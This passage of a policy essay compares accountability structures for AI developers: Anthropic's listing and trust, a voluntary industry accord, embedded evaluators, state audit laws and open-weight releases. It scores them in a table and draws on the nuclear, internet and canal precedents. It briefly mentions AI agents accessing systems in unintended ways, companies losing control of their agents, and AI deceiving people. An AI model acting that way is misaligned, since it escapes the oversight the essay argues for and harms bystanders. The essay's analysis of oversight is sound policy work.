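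Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, and that the trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on general matters or the trust in choosing a majority of the board.

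The trust may not fully control the fourth seat it needs for a majority on the seven-member board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that the trust fills three seats by itself and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If so, the trust can't install a majority that the founders oppose.

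The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. That gap seems more important than how many board seats the trust fills, because the trust acts only through directors, and they can't refuse a release if nobody is required to bring it to them.

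A public benefit corporation's structure protects its directors from pressure to sell to the highest bidder. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's high offer just because they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh that concern, but they aren't obliged to reach any particular answer. If they choose the money, neither the company's customers nor other people affected by its products can dismiss them.

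On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that neither business nor political pressure would change this. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It could cover the first year's payments from the $131.8 billion it held in September, but a long delay that drove away customers would make the rest much harder to pay.

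Like the share sale in the invented example of the island's data cable, the listing added many owners without increasing the number of people who could remove the managers. It also improved access to financial information. As with the uranium company, however, securities law requires disclosure for the benefit of investors, who need to know about costs and risks to profits. A hospital that depends on Anthropic's software won't necessarily learn from those disclosures what went wrong in the company's tests.

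### Promises, evaluators and audits

Six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Reuters reported in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) that the companies also agreed to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

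The accord fails the supervision test because nobody can enforce it. ITSO, the treaty body that supervised Intelsat, was weak, but it could at least sue the company over a contract. Auditors under the accord could still be useful if their reports gave a regulator, an insurer or a large customer a reason to act.

That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a more intrusive check, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. An evaluator inside the company could see a problem months before an outsider, and would not have to rely on a summary written for the public. But ITSO's staff also worked in the headquarters of the company they supervised, and that did not give them power. The evaluators need a right to report outside the company and protection from losing their access if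 the company dislikes a report. In the same essay, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone.

Illinois has an audit law for the most advanced AI, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't withdraw from a state law as it can from a pledge, so this audit duty comes closer to passing the test of lasting duties. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditor, how much the public can read and what happens after a bad report. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has the same problem as ITSO, which came to depend on the company it supervised for money.

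Congress could also override state laws. Reuters reports that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI. The group is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. One of its candidates, Andy Barr, supports a federal law to block states from regulating AI. Brockman has said that favouring AI doesn't mean opposing regulation, and a single national rule could be stricter than fifty state ones. But a law that blocked state regulation without comparable federal rules would remove oversight that states already provide.

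### Releasing the weights

A company can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. This gives users a much stronger form of exit than a choice between suppliers, because they can keep the version they have if the developer raises its prices, changes the model or goes bankrupt. Users without such computers can rent them from a hosting company and change hosts later. Owners of .com names have no comparable way to leave Verisign.

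A developer that releases open weights still chooses what to build next, which data to use and whether to publish the next model, and users have no part in those decisions. Competitors can start from the published model, but training one that matches the leading models takes money and chips that few organizations have. People who rely on free releases therefore depend on a developer that has no duty to continue them.

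Releasing a model's weights also makes supervision harder. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers. Users can remove safeguards, and victims may never find out who ran the model that harmed them. Because a release can't be undone, it makes sense to require broad agreement beforehand and treat silence as a refusal. Forethought's plan partly does this by making the release of weights a major decision.

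OpenAI has argued for spreading access in general, though not specifically for open weights. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They compared AI to the car, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison is partly fair, but governments imposed seat-belt laws, which did not come from drivers owning more cars, and pedestrians benefited from traffic laws without buying anything. Wide use of AI may increase demand for such rules, but it doesn't provide anyone to enforce them.

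### The results

The table uses the same scale as the earlier comparison, from 0 for almost no protection to 2 for effective protection of most people affected. OpenAI and Anthropic share a column because they get the same marks, though partly for different reasons. The marks for the shared project are based only on its terms.

| Test | Shared project, as drafted | OpenAI and Anthropic | Open-weight release |
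| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 1: partners can refuse major decisions | 1: a foundation or trust picks directors, but insiders have great influence over it | 0: users can't dismiss the developer |
| Supervision | 1: founders could switch off data centres, but no outsider supervises them | 1: states can sue, but California says it can't get full answers | 0: nobody can recall the copies |
| Lasting duties | 0: a temporary treaty with no duties for a later owner | 1: special shares protect the mission, but insiders could undo this | 1: copies outlive the developer, but its duties don't follow them |
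| Exit | 0: members ban rival projects | 2: most customers can switch | 2: users can keep their copy |
| Information | 0: strict secrecy and no right to documents | 1: public reports, but a dispute over undisclosed incidents | 1: anyone can study this model, but not plans for the next |
| Gains and losses | 1: profits for non-members, but no fund for victims | 1: large charitable stakes, but no fund for victims | 1: free use, but no fund for victims |
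| Non-customers | 0: no vote or appeal for non-members | 1: states can sue on the public's behalf | 0: victims may find nobody to hold responsible |

OpenAI's restructuring did not broaden accountability. Almost the same directors remained in charge and the nonprofit's authority shrank, though two state officials gained better tools for watching it. Anthropic's listing changed who owns the company but left control with the founders and the trust. Open weights broaden use. The shared project would broaden accountability only modestly for the eight junior partners, and for everyone outside the nine founding countries it would replace one narrow owner with another.

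The companies score highest on exit, which helps only their customers and may even hurt other people. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks in the Boston 25 News report whether American companies will loosen their safeguards to compete with open Chinese models that answer dangerous questions. If they did, customers would be leaving for a supplier that takes fewer precautions, and people whom criminals target with the model could be harmed. For AI, a reader who gives exit three times the weight of the other tests therefore has reason to check first whether customers and bystanders want the same thing.

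### The case for narrow control

Anyone who steals a trained model's weights has the whole model, and its owner can't take it back. Each country that holds part of the weights and each evaluator who can enter the building gives spies another target to bribe or hack. This is a strong reason to let very few people handle the most dangerous systems. The need to act quickly is another. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, while ICANN's five bodies have 21 days just to state their position on a petition.

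A government might use these arguments to justify taking over a company's systems. It could probably guard them better than the company does, and elected politicians would become responsible for them. But outsiders would probably lose information, as they did when the Atomic Energy Commission classified its work. Customers would have nowhere else to take complaints about a secret system. If the government were American, people in other countries would lose the limited influence they have as customers.

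Security justifies limiting who can access the model's weights or give orders in an emergency. It is a much weaker reason to limit who can judge those orders afterwards. Guards keep the public out of a nuclear reactor, yet neighbours can still challenge its licence. Inspectors with security clearance could examine an AI project and report to a legislature without publishing anything a thief could use. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker, but the public could learn a good deal from the number of times a company lost control of its agents, which would not help an attacker much.

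Even this may be too slow for a short period, for example if a hostile state were about to use similar technology. An emergency power would then need to expire on a set date unless a legislature renewed it, because otherwise its holder would decide when the emergency had ended.

### Where the older technologies mislead

A satellite can have only one operator at a time, and Panama could not take charge of the canal while the United States kept it. But an AI model can be copied, so a company could transfer it to a public body and secretly keep using it. The contract would have to cover every copy, and someone would need to check the company's computers for copies. Copying would also make it easier for a supervisor to keep service going after a bankruptcy. ITSO never got a claim on the satellites it would have needed to do this, whereas a supervisor could cheaply store a copy of a model, though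 it would still need enough chips to run the model.

Nuclear licensing is the most attractive precedent because it gave bystanders real rights, but it relied on uranium that inspectors can weigh and on reactors that take years to build in one place. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large supply of advanced chips that training requires, so Forethought's draft treaty limits how much computing a country can use to train a model without permission. Under the draft, the limit would be revised as methods improve. Better software doesn't make uranium easier to enrich, but it could let developers get the same abilities from much less computing, and a limit that covers every dangerous project today could then miss some in a few years.

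A reactor also has a fixed location, so the law can identify in advance the neighbours an accident could harm. Location would not have identified Hugging Face as a party affected by OpenAI's tests, and it had no reason to attend a hearing about them because it didn't know about them. People who never use AI may lose a job to it, or be deceived by it, in a country where the developer has no office. Most of these people can't know they are affected until it is too late, so a right to a hearing before release would need to include representatives for them, such as a public advocate with a budget and technical staff.

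The internet precedent fails for different reasons. A small backbone company was worth little unless the large ones exchanged traffic with it, so the rules that mattered governed connection between networks. An AI model can work without cooperation from rival companies. Customers can also change models more easily than they can change a .com address, so competition restrains AI prices better than it restrained the price of internet names. But a careless AI company can hurt people who have no dealings with it, while a careless backbone company mainly hurt its own customers and the networks that depended on it.

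The hardest difference to design around is how fast AI changes. Panama's canal directors serve nine years, and ICANN was supposed to review its accountability every five years. Less than nine months passed between OpenAI's agreement with California and the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of a three-year review, the company would have replaced the model under review several times. AI supervisors would need authority to act on early evidence and correct their decisions later, and a court would need the power to overrule them within weeks.
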